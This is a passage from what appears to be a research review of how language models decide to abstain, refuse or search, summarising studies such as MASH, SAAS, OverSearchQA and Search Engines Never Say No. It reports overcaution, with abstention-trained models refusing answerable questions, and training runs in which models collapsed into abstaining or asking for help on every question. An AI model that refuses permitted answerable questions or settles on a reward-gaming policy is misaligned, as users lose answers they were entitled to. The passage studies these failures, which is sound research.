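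The two-stage rule could cut both needless refusals and wrong answers because it also used what the model would have answered without the passages. This takes more computation, since the system has to sample replies both with and without them.

Every passage in this comparison was irrelevant, and ignoring the passages was always the right choice, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the rule would discard a useful passage. A passage with a false answer might also lower the model's uncertainty, and the rule could then classify it as useful.

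### Separate preferences for each case

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also uses the four combinations of whether the weights and the passages hold the answer, but trains the model on preferences. It sorts the training questions into these four groups and builds pairs of better and worse replies for each. "I don't know" is the better reply only when neither the weights nor the passages hold the answer, and in the other three groups the better reply is the correct answer.

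In-context fine-tuning on the combined examples also covered all four groups, yet that version of Qwen refused only 6% of all questions when every passage was irrelevant. Refusal was the target in only one of the four groups, so most examples trained the model to answer. Each example also showed only the desired reply. A preference pair also includes a worse reply, so the model can learn directly that refusing is wrong in one group and guessing is wrong in another.

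Sun and colleagues' method needs two labels for each question: whether the model can answer from its weights, and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. The first label alone doesn't account for what the passages supply, and training on only the second teaches the model to refuse questions it could answer without them. Neither label indicates what the model should do when its weights and the passages give different answers.

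### Documents newer than the weights

Retrieved passages often conflict with what a model learned in training because something changed after its training data ended. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that showed no sign of uncertainty when it gave health guidance based on outdated thresholds, which were higher and less protective than the current ones. Repeated sampling can miss such an error because the model may give the same wrong answer each time.

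*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates stale recall, in which a model gives an answer that used to be true, from confabulation, in which it makes one up. Of the six small models tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat had the most cases of both. Its training data ended earliest, in September 2022, so there were more years after its cutoff to ask about.

A model may also give an outdated answer after learning the new fact. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on the 2025 reform of Vietnam's administrative map. Models that had learned about the reform often answered from the old map unless the question mentioned it. In one test on places that the reform merged into others, 12 of the models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time when the prompt had no date. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so 6–70% of the time. When the prompt gave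 a date after the reform, those four did so only 0–38% of the time.

This complicates the labels for refusal training. The model would seem to know the new map only when the question mentions the reform. Training a refusal on the plain question would teach the model to decline a question it could have answered if it had been told today's date.

Retrieved documents can supply new facts, but a search may return old pages alongside new ones. For *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), Hu, Singh and colleagues collected 144 questions whose answers typically change over days or weeks. GPT-5.4 answered 49% correctly without search and 70% with it.

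To find the cause of the remaining errors, the researchers checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence, then asked the model again with only that evidence. If it answered correctly but failed again when they put the other pages back, they attributed the error to distraction. The two best systems, based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed more often at reasoning over the retrieved pages than at searching, mainly because of distraction.

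They then tested which kinds of page were most distracting. GPT-5.4-mini got 70.8% of the questions right when it saw only the correct evidence. The table shows its accuracy when they added other pages. The number and length of the added pages were similar in every row.

| Pages added to the correct evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages, and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
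| The same, plus old pages with new dates and pages with invented facts | 43.1% |
| The same, with the source addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone did little damage, because a model can usually reject them by choosing the newest page. This fails when the newest page is about something slightly different, such as a U.S. record when the question is about the world record.

Hu and colleagues also swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing their contents, and accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the source addresses of correct and unreliable pages lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. The models therefore used dates and sources to choose which page to rely on.

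Asking a model to judge each page before answering helped in some cases. With the false pages included and the source addresses visible, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%, but lowered the accuracy of GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, from 34.8% to 19.8%. These scores count only right answers, so they do not show how often a model abstained instead of giving a false answer when it could not resolve a conflict.

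### Facts missing from both the weights and the documents

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether models abstain when a fact is too new to be in either their weights or their documents. They used the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025 and wrote 300 questions about features documented later, plus 700 that the older pages could answer. One of the 300 asked how much protection copper horse armour gives. The retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond, but not copper.

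The study tested 27 models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. Without retrieval, these responded that they lacked the answer to an average of 17.1% of the 300 questions. With five retrieved passages, that rate rose to 56.4%, and accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 24.3% to 68.5%. When the models could request more passages, the rate fell to 46.4% and accuracy hardly changed.

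This result does not necessarily conflict with the lower abstention rates that Joren and colleagues found with retrieval. Their figures include questions that the text could answer, while the 56.4% covers only questions that it could not. The result agrees better with those for Qwen, which refused 3% of all questions without passages and 36% with ten irrelevant passages. Passages that describe the right subject but omit the needed fact may help a model notice that the fact is missing.

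In many failures, the model denied that the item existed. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore give no protection. Thakur and colleagues do not count this as abstaining, because the item could have been added after the model was trained. Without retrieval, eight of 13 models admitted ignorance significantly less often when step-by-step reasoning was turned on, and most often they denied that the item existed instead. The instructions did not mention that the game might contain newer items, and the researchers did not test whether saying so would help.

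They also tested three small models that other groups had fine-tuned to abstain. One, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The three models gave fewer false answers but more needless refusals, and this trade-off was about the same as among the other models. Their training had made them more cautious without making them clearly better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

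### Company documents that lack the answer

The studies above accept a correct answer from the model's weights, but companies often want their systems to answer only from the documents supplied. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 491 real queries to business systems in China, in fields such as medicine, law and finance. The study ran 13 models, mostly from 2025.

In 227 cases, the documents were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of proper refusals, at 42.7%, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct the lowest, at 6.6%. In another 309 cases, the documents contradicted each other. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the contradiction most often, in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4.1 least often, in 18.5%.

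Some of the replies behind the low refusal rates may have been correct, because the grading model was instructed to count any answer from the weights as a failed refusal. If a model answered correctly from its weights despite an unhelpful document, Zhou and colleagues would count the reply as right, while Miao and colleagues would count it as wrong. A developer therefore has to decide whether a model may answer from its weights before labelling any refusal as needless.

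The researchers also had to construct most of these cases, because only 12 of the 227 gaps and 27 of the 309 contradictions occurred naturally in the logs. Models recognised natural and constructed contradictions at similar rates, though 27 natural ones are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Some of the queries came with rules for handling evidence, such as reporting missing information or citing both sides of a conflict. All 13 models recognised contradictions more often when the query included such rules, but only two refused significantly more often when the answer was missing. Miao and colleagues suggest that this is because a contradiction is visible in the text, while a model that refuses has to judge whether the evidence is enough and set aside what it learned in training. They did not assign the rules at random, so differences between the queries may explain part of the effect.

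## From October 2025: models learn when to search, and a search request stands in for a refusal

Unlike the models in the RAG systems above, a search agent can choose to search as well as to answer or abstain. It should search for the answers to many of the questions that refusal training taught models to decline.

Searching costs time and money. Let p be the chance that the model is right without searching, s its chance after a search, k the price of the search, and c the penalty for a wrong answer, as before. If the model answers either way, searching changes its average score by

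[s − c(1 − s) − k] − [p − c(1 − p)] = (s − p)(1 + c) − k.

Searching is worthwhile when this is positive, so a low p is not enough to justify a search; s must also be higher than p. It is harder to estimate s beforehand than p, because p depends only on the model and the question, while s also depends on what the search engine will return.

### A refusal as a cue to retrieve

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this idea in *CTRLA*, adding a search trigger to Mistral-7B without retraining it. They had the model process statements while pretending to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then compared its internal activity to find a "direction" for honesty. Adding that direction to the model's activity as it wrote made its replies more honest. They found a direction for confidence in a similar way, and the system searched whenever newly written words scored too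 low on it.

The honesty adjustment made the model reply "I don't know" more often. The confidence trigger tended to miss these replies because the model's confidence was high when it wrote them. The researchers therefore added a step that looks for refusal phrases. If the model refuses before any search, the system starts one. If it refuses after reading the results, the system rewrites its query and searches again.

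CtrlA answered 76.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 62.7% when the same model received one set of documents before every question. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the refusal step contributed.

### A reward that shrinks with each search

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *MASH*, trained the decision to search into the model itself. They released the method in October 2025 and revised the paper in April 2026. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question many times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt, including any searches, is called a rollout. Its reward was

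reward = correctness × search penalty.

Correctness is 1 or 0. The search penalty is a factor between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the model searches more.

Gul and colleagues proved that a model maximising this reward should answer without searching if its chance of being right is higher than the best average reward it could get by searching. In a simplified case, if one search halves the reward and the model is right 60% of the time after searching, the average reward for searching is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The model should therefore search when its chance of being right unaided is below 30% and answer directly when it is above. If searching made it right 90% of the time, the threshold would rise to 45%.

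The penalties in the experiments were more complicated because they depended on the other rollouts. Training sampled 16 rollouts for each question and penalized only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct rollout. If no rollout was right without searching, a single search wasn't penalized, so nobody had to label questions as known or unknown beforehand.

The researchers compared three penalties on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that mostly need one look-up. The model was the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which Alibaba had not yet trained to follow instructions or abstain, and it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The second column gives the reward for a correct answer that used one search when another rollout answered correctly without searching.

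| Penalty | Reward after one unneeded search | Accuracy | Searches per question | Answered without searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.90 | 59.8% | 1.00 | 0.2% |
| Halving | 0.50 | 54.4% | 0.65 | 35% |
| Strict | 0 | 56.4% | 0.64 | 36% |

With the mild penalty, the model searched for almost everything, including questions it could reliably answer without searching. The strict penalty cut searches by more than a third and lowered accuracy by about 3 points. The strictly trained model chose sensibly when to answer without searching. It got 57.4% of those questions right, while a version trained to answer every question without search got 26% right over the whole set.

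Stricter penalties should also lower the threshold for answering unaided. Suppose eight of the 16 rollouts answer unaided, each with the same independent chance of being right, and an answer after one search is again right 60% of the time. The threshold is then about 54% under the mild penalty, 31% under halving and 16% under the strict penalty. These figures are calculated from the reward formulas, and the trained models did not match them closely.

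### Teaching the model to vary its searches first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some rollouts. If the model always searches, it can't learn which questions it could have answered without searching. Gul and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on 1,000 worked examples before reinforcement learning. They had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, write these examples and forced it to make zero, one or two searches for each question, with the number chosen at random.

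About 35% of the examples had wrong answers, and the number of searches was unrelated to what the smaller model knew. After this warm start, the model searched on about two-thirds of questions, whether or not it knew the answer. It learned to tell the two kinds of question apart only during reinforcement learning.

The warm start mattered most for questions that require several facts. On HotpotQA, a model trained with the strict penalty but no warm start stopped searching completely, and its accuracy was 27%, compared with 53% with the warm start. On Natural Questions, training with the strict penalty worked without a warm start, although accuracy was 4 points lower.

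### Removing the tool

Gul and colleagues get abstentions from this model by removing the search engine and changing nothing else. They keep any direct answer and count a search request as an abstention, so the model needs no training examples that say "I don't know".

They tested whether these abstentions matched what the model knew by sampling ten answers to each question from the untrained model. Their main measure, Delta, uses only the two extremes:

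Delta = abstention rate on questions missed all ten times − abstention rate on questions answered correctly all ten times.

Delta is zero for a model that always or never abstains, and 100 points for one that separates the two groups perfectly. Leaving out the questions in between avoids the need to decide how often a model must be right before a question counts as known.

The table shows results on Natural Questions without search. The comparison model was trained with direct preference optimisation on pairs similar to those of Cheng and colleagues. The score column, calculated from accuracy and precision, shows the total per 100 questions at c = 1.

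| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Abstains, always missed | Abstains, always known | Delta | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH, strict penalty | 20.9% | 57.4% | 85.4% | 19.3% | 66 | 5 |
| MASH, halving penalty | 18.9% | 53.6% | 85.7% | 22.9% | 63 | 3 |
| Preference training | 22.3% | 56.2% | 84.5% | 12.9% | 72 | 5 |
| Prompting with five examples | 23.4% | 42.5% | 60.2% | 15.6% | 45 | −8 |

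MASH did about as well as preference training overall, but refused more of the questions the model reliably knew. It also had a higher Delta than either version of Alignment for Honesty, the refusal training described earlier. Unlike all of these methods, it produced a model that could search. With the search tool restored, the same weights answered 56.4% of questions correctly.

MASH does not need the labels, but it takes more computation. Each training run took about 100 hours of processor time on H100 chips, while the longest refusal-training runs took four to five hours.

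The strictly trained model's abstentions fell gradually as its knowledge improved. It still abstained on 51% of the questions that the untrained model got right half the time, although the strict penalty should have led it to answer nearly all of them. On HotpotQA, it had higher precision than the preference-trained model (59.9% against 53.1%) but declined more of the always-known questions (31% against 12%).

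The training did not always carry over to other kinds of question. On Natural Questions, a version trained on HotpotQA had a Delta of 52. A version trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions all require several facts, had a Delta of about zero because it requested searches about as often for questions it knew as for those it did not. Preference training on 2WikiMultiHopQA reached 29, so the transfer problem was worse for MASH.

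### Two rewards that collapsed

A more obvious approach is to reward abstaining directly. Gul and colleagues tried this without search, using the scoring rule from the first section with c = 1, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. But within 25 training steps, the model abstained on every question in all three datasets.

The early rewards help explain this. A model that gets about a quarter of its answers right averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 when it answers, so abstaining looks better from the start. Answering only the questions it knows would score higher still, but the model has to learn which those are one question at a time. Once every rollout abstains, all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing left to learn from. The grading may have made this worse because it required an exact match with the reference answer, which marked some correct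 answers wrong. The experiment doesn't show that the same reward would fail with a stronger model or a better grader.

The second collapse came from replacing the search engine with a helper that always returned the right answer. Within 50 steps, every version of MASH learned to ask for help on every question, even with the strict penalty. Answering known questions unaided would have earned a higher reward, but asking for help already earned a high one, and the models never learned the better policy.

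In these experiments, models learned to search selectively only when the search engine sometimes failed, so a better search engine would not necessarily improve this kind of training. If the tool is removed, a model that always asks for help declines every question, which makes its abstentions useless.

### Updating the boundary during training

The questions a model can answer without search may change while it learns to search. In *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026), the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 of training to 24.3% at step 300. Labels assigned before training to mark which questions the model could answer unaided would have been out of date for many questions.

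They also found that rewarding only correct answers made the model search too much. By step 50, almost every rollout included a search. Later in training, about half of all searches came after the model had already found enough evidence. Adding a fixed penalty for every search made the model search far less, including when it needed to, and training collapsed around step 250.

SAAS measures the boundary again as the model changes. For each training question, it samples four rollouts without search and four with search, then sorts the question into one of three groups:

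| Group | Result of the rollouts | Search penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No search needed | At least two of four right without search | 0.05 for every search |
| Search needed | None right without search, at least one right with it | 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest that gave a right answer |
| Undetermined | Anything else | None |

Only fully correct rollouts incur a penalty, so the model gains nothing by skipping a search and answering wrongly. In the first stage of training, the model learns to use the search engine and earns rewards only for its answers. The penalties begin in the second stage, which starts once the model's results on held-out questions stop improving.

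The grouping is rough because it rests on four attempts. If the attempts are independent, a question that the model gets right half the time without search has about a 69% chance of going into the "no search needed" group.

On seven question sets, Qwen2.5-7B trained with SAAS answered 48.7% of questions correctly and made 0.97 searches per question. The same model trained only for correct answers answered 50.2% correctly but made 2.94 searches per question. SAAS reduced searches by two-thirds and accuracy by 1.5 points.

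When Tang and colleagues fixed the groups before training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, its accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%. Applying the penalties from the start lowered it to 40.9%. Both results support measuring the boundary during training, after the model has learned to use the tool.

Even so, the larger model searched on 46% of the questions it could answer from its weights. Training only for correct answers had raised that figure to 100%.

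### Needing a tool and benefiting from it

MASH and SAAS both penalise searches on questions that the model can answer alone. But a model may be unable to answer a question and still gain nothing from a search. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as SAAS, separates needing a tool from benefiting from it. A model needs a tool if its unaided answer is not good enough, and benefits if the tool improves its answer.

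The researchers tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a web search engine and a calculator. Each model answered questions first without the tool, then when required to use it, and then when free to choose whether to use it. Comparing the first two conditions showed whether using the tool was the better choice for each question.

The table shows results for 314 short factual questions. The last column uses the better of the first two results for each question. No real system could do this, because it requires seeing both answers first. Figures in brackets give the share of questions on which the model searched.

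| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 57% | 66% (49%) | 76% (11%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38% | 76% | 76% (100%) | 79% (41%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 69% | 69% (100%) | 76% (32%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 30% | 69% | 69% (80%) | 73% (44%) |

For the three open models, searching almost every time was wasteful but did little harm. GPT-5.5 could answer more questions without searching, so it had more correct answers that a search could spoil. Judging from its scores, forced searching corrected about 11% of its answers and turned about 19% from right to wrong. When GPT-5.5 could choose whether to search, it did so on nearly half the questions and scored only a point higher than with no searching.

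Some of these changes may be due to chance, because GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts. The correct answers to a few questions, such as who is the richest billionaire in China, also change over time, so a newer search result could have been counted as wrong.

The researchers also asked for a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and other items from real ChatGPT conversations, and scored each paragraph by the share of its factual claims that were correct. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS-120B correctly described the colour and scored 1. After searching, it wrote mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and scored 0.58. Searching worsened 32% of this model's answers on items where it had scored highly without search, and improved 44% on items where it had scored lower.

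The models' answers about whether they needed help did not reliably predict what they would do. The answers depended on how the question was worded, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help. It also misjudged when it needed to search, making some searches it didn't need and skipping others that would have helped. Mistral never searched on the same 500 items, although forcing it to search raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83.

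Models also did not manage a budget well when the prompt gave the price of each search and how many searches they had left. Most searched less as the price rose, but they usually overspent. When they had to work out the remaining number themselves, none kept their searching under control.

Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the open models' hidden states, the numbers a network computes as it reads a question. For most models, these classifiers predicted need more accurately than the models' own statements did. Predicting benefit was much harder, because a hidden state formed before the search cannot reflect what the search will return.

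A model that needs a tool doesn't always benefit from it, so letting the need classifier control the tools had mixed results. With searches allowed on 40% of the 500 items, the classifier raised one Qwen model's score from 0.74 to 0.78. On arithmetic word problems with a calculator, it lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43, because it sent Mistral to the calculator on the problems Mistral found hardest, and Mistral used the calculator badly. Requiring the calculator on every problem cut Mistral's score from 0.52 to 0.28.

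### Deciding whether to abstain after a search

Even with the best choice in hindsight, GPT-5.5 got 24% of the short questions wrong. It could not answer these alone, and the search engine did not help. Unless another search would do better, the right reply is "I don't know", but the scoring gave no credit for it. The grader was told to mark hedged answers as wrong, and in the longer task a reply with no factual claims scored zero.

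SAAS does not teach this reply either. If all eight rollouts fail, the question goes into the undetermined group, where the model is rewarded only for overlap with the reference answer. A model that guesses "New York" when the answer is "New Jersey" gets half the words right and scores 0.5, while "I don't know" scores 0. CtrlA allows the model to refuse after a search, but treats the refusal as a reason to search again. Once CtrlA reaches its limit on attempts, it has the model write a reply from its own knowledge.

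The loss for MASH can be estimated from its results on Natural Questions. The strictly trained model searched on about 64% of the questions and got 56% of those right. Assuming it attempted an answer every time it searched, answering those questions scores better than abstaining only when c is below about 1.3. At c = 3, the model would score −26 per 100 questions without the search tool, because it abstains on most of them, and −74 with it. Restoring the search engine more than doubles the model's accuracy but makes it much less suitable where mistakes are serious.

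Counting search requests as abstentions cannot solve this, because the model learns to request searches that lead to right answers. If neither the model nor the search engine can answer a question, every rollout earns zero whether it searches or guesses, so training gives the model no reason to prefer a search request, even with the tool removed. To learn to abstain after an unsuccessful search, the model needs a reward for abstaining. Researchers began adding this reward to search agents in 2026.

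## 2026: search makes models less willing to abstain, and telling them that a search failed helps some

The agents described above learned when to search, but their training never rewarded them for admitting that a search had found nothing. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, Apple and Duke University, January 2026) measured how a search tool changes existing models' willingness to abstain.

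### Matched questions with and without an answer

Their benchmark, OverSearchQA, contains 594 unanswerable questions and 594 answerable ones, of three kinds.

| Kind | Unanswerable questions | Unanswerable example | Answerable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 146 | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
| False premise | 192 | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
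| Underspecified | 256 | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

The researchers chose answerable questions similar in subject and length to the unanswerable ones, so that a model could not easily tell them apart by their wording. They also removed questions that a search could now answer, such as one about the death of a television character who was still alive when the question was labelled unanswerable.

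Nine models answered every question with and without a search tool. The tool allowed up to ten searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. Asking for clarification or correcting a false premise counted as abstaining. Another model graded the replies, and a human annotator agreed with it on 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions.

The table shows the mean results. The last column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out Hermes3-3B, a small open model.

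| | No search | Search | Change in points | Change without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% | +13.3 | +12.6 |
| Abstained, all unanswerable questions | 53.6% | 47.7% | −5.9 | −2.5 |
| Abstained, answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% | −4.6 | +0.4 |
| Abstained, false premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | −8.9 | −3.8 |
| Abstained, underspecified | 27.7% | 22.0% | −5.7 | −4.0 |

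Xie and colleagues report a 24.0% gain in answer accuracy and a 12.8% loss in abstention, both as relative changes, not percentage points. They give the mean abstention rate without search as 54.7%, but the figures for the nine models average 53.6%.

Hermes3-3B accounts for nearly two-thirds of the fall in abstention. Its rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while no other model's fell by more than 6 points and Kimi-K2's rose by half a point. For the other eight models, search reduced abstention only on questions that had a false premise or lacked a necessary detail, not on questions whose answers nobody knows.

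In one published case, Llama-3.2-3B received the question "Who was playing when the shooting started?" Without search, it asked which shooting the user meant. After one search, it described a 2004 shooting at a nightclub in Columbus, Ohio, and named the band that had been on stage. The search had supplied one possible meaning of the question, and the model adopted it. Even without search, the models abstained on only about 28% of underspecified questions, so most of their failure to abstain was there before they had the tool.

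With Hermes3-3B excluded, search added 12.6 right answers per 100 answerable questions and reduced abstentions by 2.5 per 100 unanswerable ones. If a right answer and such an abstention count equally, search helps overall as long as fewer than about five in six questions are unanswerable.

### The cost of further searches

The researchers then let o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, make more searches. The average of its answer accuracy and abstention accuracy rose from 57.4% with no search to a peak of 60.9% with a limit of three searches. With a limit of 19, the average was slightly lower, at 60.1%, and abstention accuracy had dropped from 52.3% to 46.3%.

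To measure what the extra searches cost, Xie and colleagues defined tokens per correct response. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which developers charge for a model's use. The cost of one question is

cost = g + 0.25x + 500s,

where g is the number of tokens the model writes, x the number it reads, including retrieved pages, and s the number of searches. The measure is the total cost of all questions divided by the number of correct responses, which include proper abstentions. A model that reads 1,200 tokens, writes 200 and searches once has a cost of 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000. For o4-mini, the cost of each correct response rose from 722 tokens with no search to 4,661 with a limit of three and 9,120 with a limit of 19.

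The weight of 500 is probably too low. The researchers based it on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million tokens written, but at those prices one search costs as much as writing about 8,300 tokens. The measure also favours a model that abstains at low cost. Without search, Hermes3-3B had both the lowest cost per correct response and the lowest answer accuracy (35%) of the nine models.

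More reasoning had little effect on the answers. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased answer accuracy from 74.1% to 74.6% and reduced abstention from 46.6% to 45.4%, while nearly tripling the tokens used per correct response. The 1.2-point drop in abstention is about seven questions and could be due to chance. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which searches at length to write reports, answered more questions correctly than o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, but it abstained least and used about 38,900 tokens per correct response.

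The choice of search source mattered more for cost than for accuracy. The table gives averages for six models.

| Source | Answer accuracy | Abstention | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 copy | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| General web pages, without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

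Models searched much more with the general web pages than with current Wikipedia, but abstained just as often. They abstained least with live web search, perhaps because the whole web is more likely to contain a page that seems to answer a flawed question.

Earlier questions in a conversation also affected abstention. The researchers placed up to eight questions before the one they scored. When the earlier questions were all answerable, GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on the last one as the conversation grew. When they were all unanswerable, its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly.

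### Newer models and questions with several steps

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 889 unanswerable questions that each require two to five steps. In each question, one step has a false premise, an unknown answer or a missing detail. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason.

With search, the rate of correct refusals fell for nine of the ten models, including from 39.6% to 26.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 28.5% to 25.2% for GPT-5.4. Across the models, search overturned 20–67% of the refusals that had been correct without it, and produced a correct refusal on 4–17% of the other questions. There were many more of these other questions, so the net change is smaller than the percentages suggest. GPT-5.4 lost about 10 correct refusals per 100 questions and gained about 7.

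For several models, the main effect of search was that they kept searching and never replied, so many of the lost refusals did not become false answers. Each model could make up to eight searches, and if it used them all without replying, the researchers did not ask it for an answer. Qwen3.6-27B ended 54.8% of its attempts this way. Its correct refusals fell from 34.4% to 16.2%, but its false answers also fell, from 47.2% to 26.1%. False answers fell for eight of the ten models.

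The models did best when the faulty step came last. GPT-5.4 correctly refused 38.5% of those questions but only 7.8% of those with a faulty middle step, where it had to detect the fault and disregard the plausible steps that followed.

### Few pages record that something is unknown

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues suggest that search discourages abstention because documents mostly record what people know. An encyclopedia has an article on each past World Cup, but it is unlikely to include a statement that nobody knows who will win a future one. A model that finds no such statement may conclude that it has not searched enough.

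To test this, they had a model label whether each retrieved page gave a reason to abstain, for instance by contradicting the question's premise. Only 13–22% of the pages retrieved for unanswerable questions gave one. Six models abstained on 89–99% of unanswerable questions when every retrieved page gave such a reason, and on 16–20% when none did.

The gap is large, but it does not prove that the pages caused the abstentions. Well-known false premises are more likely to have a page correcting them, and a model is also more likely to recognise them without searching. The models also wrote their own search queries, so a model already likely to reject a premise may have searched for pages correcting it. The study describes the remaining pages as supporting an answer, but the labelling instructions did not separate supportive pages from irrelevant ones.

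A controlled experiment supports part of the explanation. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models the same questions with different passages and told them to abstain if the text was insufficient. When none of the five passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. Setiawan then took a passage with the right answer, replaced that answer with a plausible wrong one (for example, changing the name of the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer), and put the edited passage among four irrelevant ones. With this set, the models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

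The instruction did not cover this case, because a page with a false answer can still be sufficient context as Joren and colleagues define it. Asking the models to first reason about whether the context was sufficient reduced the share answered only to 37.8%. Abstaining whenever an answer differed from the model's closed-book answer reduced it to 13.3%, but also discarded half of the correct answers that the models had given with good passages.

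### Prompts and planted documents

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tried three ways of prompting the models to abstain. One added a warning that the question might be unanswerable. Another added both the warning and examples, including a question about the capital of the moon with the reply "I don't know". The third had the model first decide whether a question was answerable, with instructions not to abstain merely because it was difficult and to treat it as answerable if a search might settle it.

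They also added ten invented documents per question to the search collection, each explaining why information on the topic was unavailable. The table gives averages for six models.

| Remedy | Answer accuracy | Abstention | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warning | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Warning and examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Deciding first whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
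| Planted documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

On average, each of the three prompts raised abstention by at least 10 points and lowered answer accuracy by less than 2. The tradeoff was sometimes worse. With the warning alone, Llama-3.3-70B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose 17 points, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell 5.5 points. The examples in the prompt resembled the kinds of unanswerable question in the benchmark, so the gains might be smaller for other kinds. Even with the best prompt, the models gave false answers to more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

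The planted documents had much less effect. The researchers suggest that the search engine ranked them too low, or that other pages outnumbered them. The method would also be hard to use, because somebody would have to know which questions were unanswerable. Planting such documents for answerable questions, as the researchers did, puts false statements into the collection.

### A search tool that reports failure

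No search engine could answer any of the unanswerable questions in OverSearchQA. Perhaps more often, a question has an answer but the collection being searched lacks it. The search engine then still returns its closest matches, so a failed search looks much like a successful one.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when the tool reports the failure instead. They used 557 questions that agents could answer from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, then reran each question after removing every passage that contained the answer. In some of these runs the tool returned its closest matches as usual. In others it returned only a message that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the information. The agents had no advance notice that the tool could return this message.

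The researchers knew which questions no longer had an available answer, so the tool reported failure on exactly those. They compared this with using a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, to tell the model to reply "unknown" if the search results did not support an answer. The table shows how often six models abstained when the answer was missing, averaged over two question sets.

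| Model | Usual results | Usual results, with system prompt | Failure message | Failure message that suggests replying "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 5% |

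For the first three models, the failure message worked far better than the system prompt. It cut their wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5% on average. An empty list of results worked nearly as well, with 79% abstention compared with 84% for the message. A warning that the results might be irrelevant, followed by the usual passages, raised abstention only from 24% to 29%.

The warning's failure suggests that the message worked because it left the models with no passage to copy from. When the tool returned its usual results, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. The two Qwen models could also answer few questions from memory, getting only 3–6% right once the passages were gone. Haiku 4.5 could answer more, and it ignored the message more often on the question set where its memory was better. These results fit the explanation, but the study did not test it directly.

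### Models that answer anyway

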